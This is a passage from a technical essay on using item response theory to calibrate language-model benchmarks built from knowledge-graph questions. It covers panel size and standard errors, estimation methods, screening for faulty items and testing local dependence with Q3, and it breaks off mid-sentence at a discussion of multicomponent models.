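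Repeated runs show how stable an answer is, but they are a poor substitute for more models. Sun and colleagues ran each model up to 32 times per item. The simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) give each model five independent attempts and treat the number of successes as binomial. Independence is doubtful for recall, since a model that has stored a fact will usually get it right every time. If 30 models answer an item five times each, the binomial calculation counts 150 independent answers, and the smallest possible standard error is 0.16 logits. If each model's five answers never differ, there are only 30 independent answers, and the smallest possible standard error is 0.37 logits. Repeating a sample of items a few times would show whether the answers vary between runs.

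Assembling the matrix can also introduce errors. Bulut recomputed each run's success rate from its task-level results and compared it with the reported rate. One run with a reported rate of 69.6% had every task marked as failed. In an IRT fit, that row would have looked like an extremely weak model and added false failures to the task columns.

### How precisely a panel can fix a difficulty

Under the 1PL, the standard error of a difficulty has the same form as that of an ability, except that the sum runs over the models that answered the item:

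SE(b) = 1 / √(Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ))

where Pᵢ is model i's chance of success. Each term is at most 0.25, so N models give a standard error of at least 2/√N.

| Models in the panel | Standard error at 50% success (logits) | Standard error at 10% success (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

These figures assume independent models with known abilities, all equally likely to succeed. If the abilities instead have a standard deviation of one logit around the item's difficulty, the 30-model figure rises from 0.37 to 0.40. If Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models were equivalent to 95 independent ones, their figure would be at least 0.20.

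With a standard error of 0.37, the 95% interval for an item's difficulty is about 1.4 logits wide, and two items must differ by about a logit before the panel's answers can show which is harder. This is too imprecise for comparing individual two-hop questions, but it matters much less for a test's average difficulty, because independent errors tend to cancel. Over 150 items, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.03, while a model's ability estimate on a test of that length varies by 0.16 or more.

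Errors that many items share do not cancel out. For example, a panel without Chinese-built models would probably overestimate the difficulty of every question about Chinese culture, and adding more of these questions would not reduce the error.

Items that every model fails have no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, because their likelihood is the product of the models' probabilities of failing, which keeps rising towards 1 as the difficulty b increases. For items that every model passes, the estimate goes to minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with unanswered ones, reducing their set from 5,255 items to 5,067.

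A prior distribution makes the estimate finite but then largely determines it. Suppose 30 models of ability 0 all fail an item. If the prior for difficulty is a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable difficulty is 2.4. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 4.2. The answers alone support only a lower bound. If the difficulty were below about 2.25, the chance of all 30 models failing would be less than 5%. For obscure facts, it is better to record "above 2.25" and try the item again on stronger models than to delete it, because deleting such items would remove the hard end of the scale.

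### One, two or three parameters

The 1PL model estimates only a difficulty for each question. The 2PL also estimates a discrimination, and it usually fits the data better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight.

A better fit does not guarantee that the extra parameters are reliable. Dhar and colleagues fitted all three models separately to each translation of the same questions. On school mathematics, agreement between languages on the ranking of items (from 0 to 1) was 0.54 for the 1PL's difficulties but only 0.19 for the 2PL's discriminations. They then selected the most informative half of the items under each IRT model, and compared rankings of held-out language models on that half with rankings on the full set. For multiple-choice questions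 from MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 with the 1PL, 0.83 with the 2PL and 0.69 with the 3PL.

Small panels make discrimination estimates especially unstable, because an item that happens to separate the models perfectly gets an infinite estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL separately to each half of their panel. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Priors that pulled extreme values inwards raised this to 68%.

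Choosing between the 1PL and the 2PL often makes little difference to ability estimates. Bulut found that the 2PL fitted the coding data better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. The 1PL is a reasonable starting point for short-answer graph questions and a panel of about 100 models. A 2PL with priors can then show whether any conclusion depends on assuming that all questions discriminate equally.

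Guessing is a stronger reason to add a parameter for multiple-choice items. Dhar and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL selected nearly the same items for open-answer mathematics but agreed much less on multiple choice. However, only models well below an item's difficulty provide evidence about its guessing floor. If the panel has 20 such models and the true floor is 0.25, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily come out at 0.10 or 0.40. With a small panel, fixing the floor at one divided by the number of options is probably safer than estimating it, provided the wrong options are all plausible.

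### How the estimators work

The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, finds the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed matrix most probable. But every added model brings another unknown ability, so the difficulty estimates don't converge on their true values as the panel grows. Paquin and Jain rejected the method for this reason. The bias shrinks as each model answers more items, so it would have been tiny with their 14,042 items, but it matters on short tests.

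Marginal maximum likelihood removes the individual abilities from the first stage. It treats them as draws from a distribution, usually a standard normal, and averages over it:

L = ∏ᵢ ∫ [∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xᵢⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xᵢⱼ)] φ(θ) dθ

where xᵢⱼ is model i's result on item j and φ is the assumed distribution. The program finds the item parameters that maximise L, then uses them to estimate each model's ability. The method needs a realistic φ and enough models, and its computing cost grows with the number of items. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared it with variational inference on human answers precisely because it would not scale to the larger machine datasets that followed.

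Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with a prior for every unknown, then samples combinations of abilities and item parameters in proportion to their probability given the answers. If most of the sampled values for an item's difficulty fall between 0.8 and 1.6, the difficulty probably lies in that range. MCMC needs sensible priors, a lot of computing time and evidence that the sampler has converged. Sun and colleagues checked that separate chains agreed, that the draws contained enough independent information, and that few or no steps had failed numerically.

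Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It describes the unknowns with simple distributions, often a separate normal curve for each, and adjusts their centres and widths to match the true posterior as closely as possible. This makes it fast enough for millions of answers. However, separate curves don't capture how errors in one parameter depend on errors in another, so the estimated uncertainty tends to be too small.

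Evidence on the accuracy of variational inference is mixed. In simulations of educational and psychological tests, *Fitting Bayesian Item Response Theory Models Using Deep Learning* reports low error and bias for both variational inference and a form of MCMC. Dhar and colleagues found that variational inference recovered 1PL difficulties well, but that the prior overwhelmed the data in the 2PL and 3PL, so they switched to searching for the single most probable set of values. Paquin and Jain used variational inference for a 2PL with ten times as many models as Dhar and colleagues. Their estimated difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, compared with 1 for the prior, so the prior did not dominate.

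### What simulations show about small panels

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of estimators. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, so they knew the true values. They tested marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator, which uses one network for the test-takers and another for the items. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they examined whether each method could run, how it scaled, and how well it recovered model rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics.

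No estimator was reliable in every setting. The classical ones, presumably marginal maximum likelihood and MCMC, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few test-takers or their abilities were not normally distributed. Knowledge-graph questions are prone to both problems, because it is easy to generate many questions, but there are few models to test and they cluster at similar abilities. Bulut reports that the study found poor recovery of item parameters with 30 test-takers, which is consistent with the 0.37-logit limit.

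According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate data from their own fitted model to check how accurately they can recover abilities and difficulties. The evaluator treats the estimates as true, generates new matrices of the same size, refits the model to each one and compares the new estimates with the originals. The comparison should be in logits, because correlations can make the estimates look more accurate than they are. In Bulut's own simulated leaderboards, which had 27 to 54 runs each, estimated and true task difficulties correlated at 0.96. Since the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, that correlation is compatible with a typical error of about 0.4 logits per task. The check also assumes that the fitted model is correct, so it cannot reveal related language models or dependent items unless the evaluator builds them into the simulation.

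Some studies nevertheless calibrate on about a dozen models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the pseudo-Siamese estimator to 12 models across 11 benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also used 12, and conclude from a leave-one-out analysis that this is enough for stable difficulties. The analysis is weak support, because each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models. Even if all items were equally difficult and the estimates differed only through noise, estimates from 11 models would correlate at about 0.96 with estimates from all 12. Running each model 32 times on each item helps more, but by an unknown amount. The best possible standard error is between 0.10 logits, if all runs are independent, and 0.58, if a model's runs always agree. A dozen well-spread models may be enough to describe a benchmark's overall spread of difficulty, but they are too few for reusing the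 difficulty of one particular item.

### ATLAS, a calibration on more than 3,000 models

ATLAS is at the other extreme. It is an adaptive testing system that picks each question based on its current estimate of the model's ability. Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ATLAS's 3PL item parameters on answers from a public leaderboard in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026). The five benchmarks covered commonsense, science, mathematics and truthfulness, and the panels ranged from 3,467 to 4,680 models.

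Li and colleagues kept only models with complete answers and dropped those below the 0.1st percentile of ability, partly to bring the distribution closer to a normal curve. They set aside a tenth of the remaining models for testing. They also removed items that more than 95% of models answered correctly, items with almost no variation, and items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. This left between 627 and 5,600 items per benchmark. Fitting the 3PL to all the items at once would have taken too much computation, so they calibrated subsets of at least 100 items. Because every model had answered every item, they used the models to link the subsets' scales.

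Li and colleagues measured the fit of ATLAS with the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which compares the associations between items in the data with those the fitted model predicts. By convention, values below 0.05 are good and values up to 0.08 are acceptable. The RMSEA for ATLAS ranged from 0.044 on GSM8K to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, and residual correlations between items averaged close to zero. They also computed RMSEA for *TinyBenchmarks*, an earlier method calibrated on 395 models, and got values between 364 and 647. Values that large seem more likely to reflect a numerical failure than poor fit.

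The good fit partly reflects the filters, which removed the items that agreed least with the rest. The division into subsets may also hide dependence between items. A fit statistic computed within a subset never compares items from different subsets, although Li and colleagues argue that a shared panel makes these statistics reflect the whole calibration. The 5,600 HellaSwag items were divided into 50 subsets, so if the assignment was random, only about 2% of all pairs fell in the same subset. An evaluator who copied this design for graph questions would separate most items that share a fact, and the RMSEA would miss much of the dependence between them.

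The 3,000 leaderboard models are also not independent, since many belong to the same family. Li and colleagues tested whether difficulty estimates transfer to an unseen family by withholding all 321 Mixtral models from calibration on the science benchmark ARC. The error in predicting a model's raw accuracy rose from about 3.2 percentage points to 4.4, so the estimates transferred fairly well, at least for total scores. Individual facts that Mixtral models happen to know could still be much easier for them than estimated.

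### Screening for faulty items

The response matrix can expose wrong answer keys that earlier checks missed. If a key is wrong, models that know the right answer score 0, so strong models may do no better on that item than weak ones. The item-total correlation, which is the correlation between results on one item and the models' total scores, then falls towards zero or becomes negative. A scalability coefficient shows whether the sum of an item's covariances with every other item exceeds what chance would produce. Truong and colleagues also use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two items would correlate if each right-or-wrong result came from an underlying continuous trait. Under the 1PL, only sampling error should make any of these statistics negative.

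The three methods were tested on GSM8K with answers from 90 language models. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, so a randomly chosen question would have about a 9% chance of being one of them. All three methods found the known errors faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models, but none found them all, and the methods flagged different questions.

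Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions, ranked by tetrachoric correlation, in each of nine benchmarks. Up to 84% had real faults. In GSM8K, they found 16 invalid questions that the earlier reviewers had missed, including one where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The share of flagged questions that were faulty rose as the panel included more models and organisations.

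*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes a coefficient that measures how much of the variation in one item's scores can be explained by a rising curve fitted to another item's scores. Averaged over item pairs, it ranked faulty items at least as well as a wide range of established statistics in five datasets. Its advantage should be small for items scored only 0 or 1. A curve through two points is a line, so for positively related items the coefficient equals the square of their ordinary correlation. It could help more with graded scores, such as the number of facts a model gets right about an entity.

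Hardy and colleagues count an item as bad if it draws on skills outside the intended construct, even when its answer key is correct. A valid item can therefore fail the screen because it measures a different kind of knowledge. Suppose 90 items depend on one ability and ten depend on another, unrelated one. If all difficulties equal the panel's average ability and both abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, an item from the larger group correlates with the total score at about 0.42, and an item from the smaller group at about 0.07. ATLAS's cut-off of 0.1 would delete all ten items in the smaller group, though nothing is wrong with them. Truong and colleagues show that correlations between items can even be negative when the items draw on different enough abilities. The example is extreme because language models' abilities usually rise together, but questions about one country's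 culture could come close to it if the models in the panel that know that culture are otherwise weak.

When the panel is small, a cut-off on the correlation between an item and the total also removes some valid items by chance. If an item's true correlation is 0.3, its measured correlation will fall below 0.1 in about 12% of panels of 30 independent models and about 1% of panels of 100, while the same cut-off is harmless with 3,000 models.

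The evaluator should treat a low correlation as a reason to inspect an item. For graph questions, the stored record of facts, entities and relations makes this easier. If the flagged items all use one triple, that triple may be wrong. If they share a topic but use different triples, and their keys are correct, they more likely measure a separate ability. Deleting them would make the graph's questions look more unidimensional than they are. The evaluator should therefore remove only items with a confirmed fault and keep the unscreened matrix for testing the assumptions.

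## Testing whether questions that share facts are locally independent

Even among language models of equal ability, those that answer one question correctly are more likely to answer another that relies on the same fact. A short calculation gives the size of this effect before collecting any answers. For example, "In which city did Marie Antoinette's mother die?" and "In what year was Marie Antoinette's mother born?" both rely on the fact that her mother was Maria Theresa. The first question also requires knowing that Maria Theresa died in Vienna, and the second that she was born in 1717.

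Among language models of one ability, let p be the share that know the first fact and q the share that know each second fact. Assume that a model answers correctly exactly when it knows both facts, which rules out guesses, shortcuts and failures to combine what it knows. Assume also that models know the three facts independently of one another, and that a model which recalls the shared fact for one question recalls it for the other. Each question then has a success rate of pq. Both answers are right when a model knows all three facts, which has probability pq². Independent answers would both be right with probability p²q². The covariance is the difference:

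Cov = pq² − p²q² = pq²(1 − p)

Dividing by the variance of a single answer, pq(1 − pq), gives the correlation:

ρ = q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, models answer each question correctly 56% of the time, and the two answers correlate at about 0.55. A model that gets one question right has an 80% chance of getting the other right, while a model that gets it wrong has a 25% chance. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes a way to express such a gap in logits. The analyst treats the second question as two items, one for test-takers who got the first question right and one for those who got it wrong, and compares the two items' difficulties, which here differ by about 2.5 logits.

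The correlation is higher when fewer models know the shared fact: ρ rises to 0.74 if only 30% know it and falls to 0.17 if 95% do. A one-hop question about the shared fact correlates more strongly with each two-hop question than the two-hop questions do with each other. For example, "Who was Marie Antoinette's mother?" has a correlation of √0.55, or 0.74, with either question above.

Relaxing the assumptions weakens the dependence but does not remove it. If models that know both facts combine them only 70% of the time, independently for each question, ρ drops from 0.55 to 0.28. If models instead have a separate 30% chance of reaching each answer by a shortcut that needs neither fact, ρ drops to 0.31. These figures are derived, and nobody appears to have published the correlation for graph-generated multi-hop questions answered by language models.

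### The loss of precision

Under the 1PL, 40 items with a success rate of 56% give a calculated standard error of 0.32 logits. Suppose the 40 items form ten groups of four, and the items in each group share a first fact. The correction for related language models in a panel also applies to related items, so n items in groups of m carry as much information as n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. With ρ = 0.55, the 40 items carry as much information as about 15 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 0.52 logits.

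An error of that size can change whether a difference between models appears significant. If two language models differ by one logit on this test, the gap is 2.2 standard errors wide using the calculated errors, which most analysts would call significant, but only 1.4 using the true errors. Writing more questions about the same ten facts hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 10/ρ, or about 18. Adding new groups does help. With 400 items in 100 groups, the true error falls to 0.16, though the calculated error of 0.10 is still too small by the same ratio.

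Grouping also makes calibration errors correlated: when items share a fact, the same models unexpectedly pass or fail all of them, so the errors in their estimated difficulties move together. With a panel of 30 models and groups of four items with ρ = 0.55, the standard error of the average difficulty of 150 items rises from 0.03 to 0.05, which is still small compared with the uncertainty in a model's ability.

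### What else questions can share

A graph question can depend on another for several reasons besides a common fact:

- The same entity: a language model whose training data included many texts about Maria Theresa probably knows several facts about her.
- The same relation: a model may know where people died but not who taught them.
- The same template: a model that misreads an awkward phrase will misread it in every item that uses it.
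- The same source page: a model that learned one sentence of a Wikipedia article may well have learned the next.
- The same answer: a model that guesses "Vienna" whenever it is unsure about a Habsburg gets credit on every item with that key.

The three facts in each KGHaluBench prompt form such a group by design, and the filter that rejects responses about the wrong entity acts like a shared first hop. If 80% of responses pass the filter and 70% of the facts in those responses are right, the formula above gives a correlation of 0.32 between the scores for any two of the three facts.

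Christensen and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms of local dependence. In response dependence, one answer constrains another. For example, a person who can walk several miles can also walk one. The one-hop question about Marie Antoinette's mother and the two-hop question about that mother's death are related in this way if models answer the second by first identifying the mother. In multidimensionality, a group of items draws on an ability of its own, as questions with the same relation might. Both mechanisms leave correlations that the single ability does not explain, so a test for leftover correlation will detect either one but does not show which one is present.

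The graph records which facts and entities questions share, but similar wording is harder to define. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how similar each pair of items was in structure and meaning. The items came from a 36-item questionnaire about romantic relationships, answered by 35,278 people. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the correlations between items that remained after fitting an IRT model. The corresponding figures for two standard measures of text similarity, word overlap and cosine similarity, were −0.10 and 0.06.

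That result is weaker evidence about templates than it looks, because the combined rating gave meaning a weight of 0.7 and correlated at 0.98 with the meaning score alone. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, but the fitted model seems to have had only one. Two items about anxiety would then have similar meanings and remain correlated after accounting for the model's single trait, even if their wording had no effect. A similar rating could still help find near-duplicate graph questions that use different identifiers in the graph.

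### Measuring dependence with Q3

The most widely used test statistic for local dependence is Q3, which Yen introduced in 1984. The analyst fits an IRT model and computes a residual for every language model i and item j, which is the actual result minus the predicted probability:

dᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ

If the predicted probability of a right answer is 0.56, a right answer leaves a residual of 0.44 and a wrong one a residual of −0.56. Q3 for two items is the correlation between their residuals across the panel. A high value means models that did better than predicted on one item also tended to do so on the other.

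The expected average Q3 for independent items is slightly below zero. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation for this value, −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. In the 1PL, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a model's ability makes its predicted total equal its actual total, so its residuals sum to zero. If some residuals are positive, others must be negative, which lowers the correlations. The approximation gives −0.125 for nine items and −0.007 for 150, so the bias matters mainly on short tests.

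To correct for bias in Q3, analysts subtract the average Q3 over all pairs of items from each pair's value, but they disagree about how large the result must be to indicate dependence. Christensen and colleagues found published cut-offs for unadjusted Q3 ranging from 0.1 to 0.7, usually without justification. They then simulated 10,000 data sets with no dependence in each of 204 set-ups and recorded the largest Q3 in each data set. No single cut-off suited all the set-ups, because the largest value grew with the number of items and shrank with the number of test-takers. The adjusted value was more stable. As a rough guide, they suggest that a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average indicates dependence, and that the Q3 of independent items is unlikely to exceed the average by 0.3.

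Their set-ups had 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 test-takers. A panel of language models is often smaller and answers far more items, and both differences raise the Q3 values that chance can produce. With 30 independent models, Q3 for one pair of items has a standard error of about 0.19, so about 15% of independent pairs would exceed 0.2. Among the 780 pairs on a 40-item test, the largest Q3 would typically be about 0.54, as high as the correlation derived above for a shared fact. With 100 models, the largest would still be about 0.31.

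The better approach is to simulate a reference distribution, a method also called a parametric bootstrap. The analyst simulates thousands of response matrices from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and records the largest Q3 to see how high it goes by chance. In Christensen and colleagues' worked example, teachers had rated 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine signs of hyperactivity. The largest Q3 was 0.34, between "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn". Subtracting the average Q3 of −0.12 gives an adjusted value of 0.46. Only 1% of the simulated data sets produced an adjusted value above 0.31.

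They consider tests with a known theoretical distribution even better. But those distributions usually hold only for large samples, so simulation is safer for a panel of 30 or 100.

Naming the suspect pairs in advance allows a lower cut-off for detecting dependence. In the same example, the 5% cut-off for unadjusted Q3 was between 0.05 and 0.07 for one pair chosen beforehand, compared with 0.19 for the largest value among all 36 pairs. Most test developers have to guess which items might depend on each other, but the author of a graph test has a table of the facts behind each item and can list the suspect pairs before collecting any answers.

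### Why the average says little

A mean Q3 near zero does not show that questions are locally independent. Under the 1PL with maximum-likelihood abilities, each language model's residuals sum to zero whether or not the questions are independent. If the residuals also have equal variances across the n questions, the mean Q3 is exactly −1/(n − 1) either way. Positive correlations between questions that share facts are offset by more negative correlations between other pairs, so the mean does not change.

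In the test of ten groups of four, where all 40 items are equally difficult, every pair would have an expected Q3 of about −0.03 if the items were independent. If the items in each group shared a fact, the 60 pairs within groups would average 0.51 and the 720 pairs across groups would average −0.07, but the overall mean would still be −0.03.

A small average correlation would matter even if the analyst knew each model's true ability and the residuals had no such constraint. In the earlier example of 100 groups of three questions, a correlation of 0.5 within each group would double the variance of the total score, but the average correlation over all pairs would be only 0.003.

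*Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, a study of a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer, reports a mean Q3 of −0.016, close to the −0.019 that the approximation predicts. The largest adjusted Q3 was 0.703, between the items on numbness at rest and numbness during activity. A content review found that the highly correlated pairs were related but conceptually distinct. That may justify keeping both items, but it does not make the answers independent. Two graph questions can likewise be about different things and still depend on one fact.

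### Comparing pairs that share a fact with pairs that do not

A more useful statistic is the mean Q3 of pairs that share a fact minus the mean Q3 of pairs that share nothing. Averaging over many pairs makes it precise. With 30 independent language models, the mean over 60 pairs has a standard error of about 0.025 if the items are independent, so a difference of 0.1 would be easy to detect, although 30 models are too few to reveal much about any single pair.

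To see how large a difference chance can produce, the analyst can shuffle the group labels among the items several thousand times, keeping the group sizes the same, and recompute the difference each time. Shuffling leaves the response matrix unchanged, so it preserves the extra variation in all Q3 values that related models in the panel cause. A parametric bootstrap that simulates independent models would miss this variation. Christensen and colleagues cite an earlier permutation test based on Q3 that controlled false positives and detected more dependence than a fixed cut-off of 0.2.

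Pairs that share a fact usually also share an entity and a topic, so a raw difference in Q3 does not show that the shared fact is responsible. The analyst can compare pairs that share a fact with pairs that share only an entity, and compare the entity-only pairs with pairs that share only a relation or a template. Regressing Q3 on all these kinds of overlap makes the comparisons in one step, again with shuffled labels providing the reference distribution. Shuffling only among items with similar difficulties and the same number of hops keeps those features from producing a difference themselves.

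The ability estimate partly reflects the group under test, which lowers Q3 within that group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses IRT to grade language models' answers against lists of criteria. To test how well it predicts the verdict on one criterion, it infers the answer's quality from the others. An analyst can similarly estimate ability without the group that contains the pair. This matters most on short tests. With only three groups of four items, including the group would lower the expected Q3 within it from 0.55 to about 0.42. Excluding the group raises Q3 by a smaller amount, because both residuals then contain the same error in ability. The analyst should therefore compute the reference distribution in the same way.

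### Low Q3 in ATLAS, leftover dependence elsewhere

Li and colleagues report Q3 separately for each of the five benchmarks in ATLAS, their adaptive testing system.

| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
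| ARC | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well at the level of a benchmark, and attribute the exceptions to shared templates or overlapping topics. Each benchmark has responses from at least 3,467 language models, so the pairs above 0.20 are not sampling noise. They are also numerous, since HellaSwag's 5,600 items form 15.7 million pairs, and 1% of those is about 157,000. If the percentage refers only to pairs that Li and colleagues calibrated in the same subset, the number is about 3,100.

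Low values in a similar table would not show that graph questions are independent. In the bank of 100 groups of three, with a panel as large as the one for ATLAS, only the 0.7% of pairs that share a fact would exceed 0.20, a smaller share than in four of the five benchmarks. The 99th percentile would be below 0.05 because the dependent pairs are less than 1% of all pairs. The bank would therefore look more independent than most of the benchmarks in ATLAS, although its true standard errors would be 41% larger than the calculated ones.

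Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reach a less favourable conclusion about leaderboard questions. They analysed more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks, including graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following. In each of 400 rounds, they drew a small sample of items from every benchmark and fitted several ability structures, from a single ability to combinations of general and specific ones. They used a score test on each pair of items to measure the evidence for letting their residuals correlate and to get an approximate size and sign for that correlation.

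Items still depended on each other under every structure they tried, including the best-fitting ones. The structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. The most significant overestimate was between items testing instruction following and items from a test of multi-step reasoning over stories.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues show how an unmodelled trait can produce this pattern. Suppose language models differ in a trait z, such as how reliably they follow a required answer format, and items a and b depend on it with weights w_a and w_b. If z is unrelated to the modelled abilities and has variance σ², leaving it out adds a covariance of

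w_a · w_b · σ²

to the unexplained part of the two items' underlying continuous scores. It affects every pair of items that depends on the format, whatever their subjects. For graph questions, a grader that insists on an exact match could have the same effect. The score test cannot identify the cause, as they acknowledge, so a large value does not prove that two questions are redundant.

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because a bank can have few strongly dependent pairs and still contain many weak dependencies that follow a pattern. The table for ATLAS shows how many pairs within one benchmark have a large Q3, whereas the score tests check for any systematic dependence and, with thousands of language models, can detect correlations far below 0.20. The data also differed. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues mixed benchmarks with different formats and scoring rules, while Li and colleagues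 kept each benchmark separate and had already removed the items that agreed least with the rest.

Part of the remaining dependence may come from the panel. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn that related entries on the leaderboard inflate precision and bias the estimated structure towards the dominant model families. If a third of a panel descends from one base model that answers questions on two unrelated facts correctly, the items on those facts will have a positive Q3. Neither study examined items that share facts by design. ATLAS is the closer comparison for a graph test with one format and one grader, but we cannot assume that its low values apply to such a test.

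### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use at most one item per shared-fact group in any test. This rule is easy to follow when the evaluator assembles the test, because a graph can supply 40 items from 40 different groups, which brings the true standard error down to 0.32. Applying it to a finished test wastes data, since keeping only one item from each of the ten groups raises the standard error from 0.52 to 0.64. The bank can still hold several items per fact, as long as no model receives two of them in one test.

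The rule of one item per group matters most in adaptive testing, where the program stops once the calculated standard error is low enough. If the chosen items share facts, it will stop too early. Huang and colleagues simulated 20-item adaptive tests and limited how many similar items the program could choose. With the limit, the typical error in ability rose about 8%, from 0.106 to 0.115. Their limit was looser than one item per group, since it allowed up to ten items from each of four clusters. But their questionnaire had only 36 items to choose from, and a large bank of knowledge-graph questions should meet the stricter rule more easily.

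Groups in a graph often overlap, which makes the rule harder to apply. Among the five questions about Marie Antoinette, Maria Theresa and Vienna in the earlier table, at most two can appear together without sharing a fact, and even those two share an entity. The evaluator has to decide which overlaps to forbid, and comparing Q3 across types of overlap can help. If pairs that share only an entity have Q3 values like those of unrelated pairs, the evaluator has no reason to exclude them.

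A group of questions can also be combined into one item with a score from 0 to 4. A partial credit model, which extends the 1PL to items with several score levels, estimates the difficulty of moving from each score to the next. In the hyperactivity data, Christensen and colleagues found that combining dependent items gave a better fit and more information than deleting one of each pair. This remedy suits KGHaluBench, where the three facts about an entity form a natural unit.

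The steps are hard to estimate for two-hop questions in a small panel. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, about 30% of language models would get all four items in a group wrong, compared with under 4% if the items were independent. Only 2% would get exactly one right, which is fewer than one model on average in a panel of 30. Group scores also discard the difficulty of each question, so the evaluator cannot compare one-hop and two-hop items within a group.

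Standard errors clustered by group leave the ability estimates as they are and correct only their stated precision. Under the 1PL, the evaluator adds up a model's residuals within each group, squares each sum and computes

SE(θ) = √(Σ_g (Σ_{j in g} dⱼ)²) / Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)

where g runs over the groups and j over the items. When residuals in a group have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. In the 40-item example, the formula gives 0.52 on average. It requires no assumption about why the items in a group are related, only that different groups are independent.

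With ten groups, the clustered standard error is uncertain by roughly a quarter, and a 95% interval should extend about 2.3 standard errors either way instead of 2. Overlapping groups have to be merged, and a hub such as the United States could join most of the test into one group, which would make the formula useless. Clustering also does not correct the item parameter estimates. In a 2PL, for instance, a large group of dependent items can pull the ability estimate towards the facts they share, which makes their estimated discriminations too high.

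A testlet model represents the dependence directly. It gives every language model i an extra effect γ for each group g:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θᵢ + γᵢ_g − bⱼ

The group effects have a mean of zero, are independent of general ability, and have a variance estimated from the data. A variance near zero means that the group explains almost nothing beyond general ability. A correlation of 0.55 between items corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 logits, which may well exceed the spread of ability in the panel. An item that relies on two shared facts can have an effect for each. With a small panel, estimating one variance for all groups is safer than estimating a separate one for each.

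A testlet model and an ordinary 1PL put difficulties on different scales. If the testlet effect has a standard deviation of 3 logits, one logit in the ordinary fit corresponds to about two in the testlet fit. An evaluator who calibrates half a bank with each model would need to convert one set of difficulties before comparing the two.

Testlet models also require the groups to be specified. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead places language models and items in a shared space and adds a term to the Rasch model for the distance between them. Items that the same models unexpectedly pass should end up close together, which could reveal dependence that the graph doesn't record. But a space with only a few dimensions is unlikely to separate hundreds of small groups, so where the graph records the shared facts, it seems better to use them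 to define the groups.

The effect of a shared fact is closer to all or nothing than the smoothly varying testlet effect used to approximate it. A language model that does not know who Marie Antoinette's mother was can hardly answer any two-hop question that depends on that fact, however easy the second fact is. In the example, 30% of language models score zero on a group of four questions and 57% score three or four, while few score one or two. A normal distribution of group effects describes that split poorly. The testlet model should still give a more realistic standard error for ability than the ordinary 1PL, but its difficulty estimates for items within such a group are less reliable.

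## How chaining facts changes the chance of a correct answer

A language model has to get every fact in the chain right to answer a multi-hop question, so a missing fact makes related questions fail together. Needing every fact also changes how the chance of success on a single multi-hop question rises with ability, and none of the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL formulas describes such a question exactly.

### Multiplying the hops

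Psychologists met this problem in reasoning tests. To solve a verbal analogy, a person has to find the rule that connects two words and then pick the option that fits the rule. In 1980 Susan Embretson, then publishing as Susan Whitely, proposed a model in which a person succeeds only by completing every step. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, give each step k its own ability θₖ and difficulty bₖ, and multiply the steps' probabilities:

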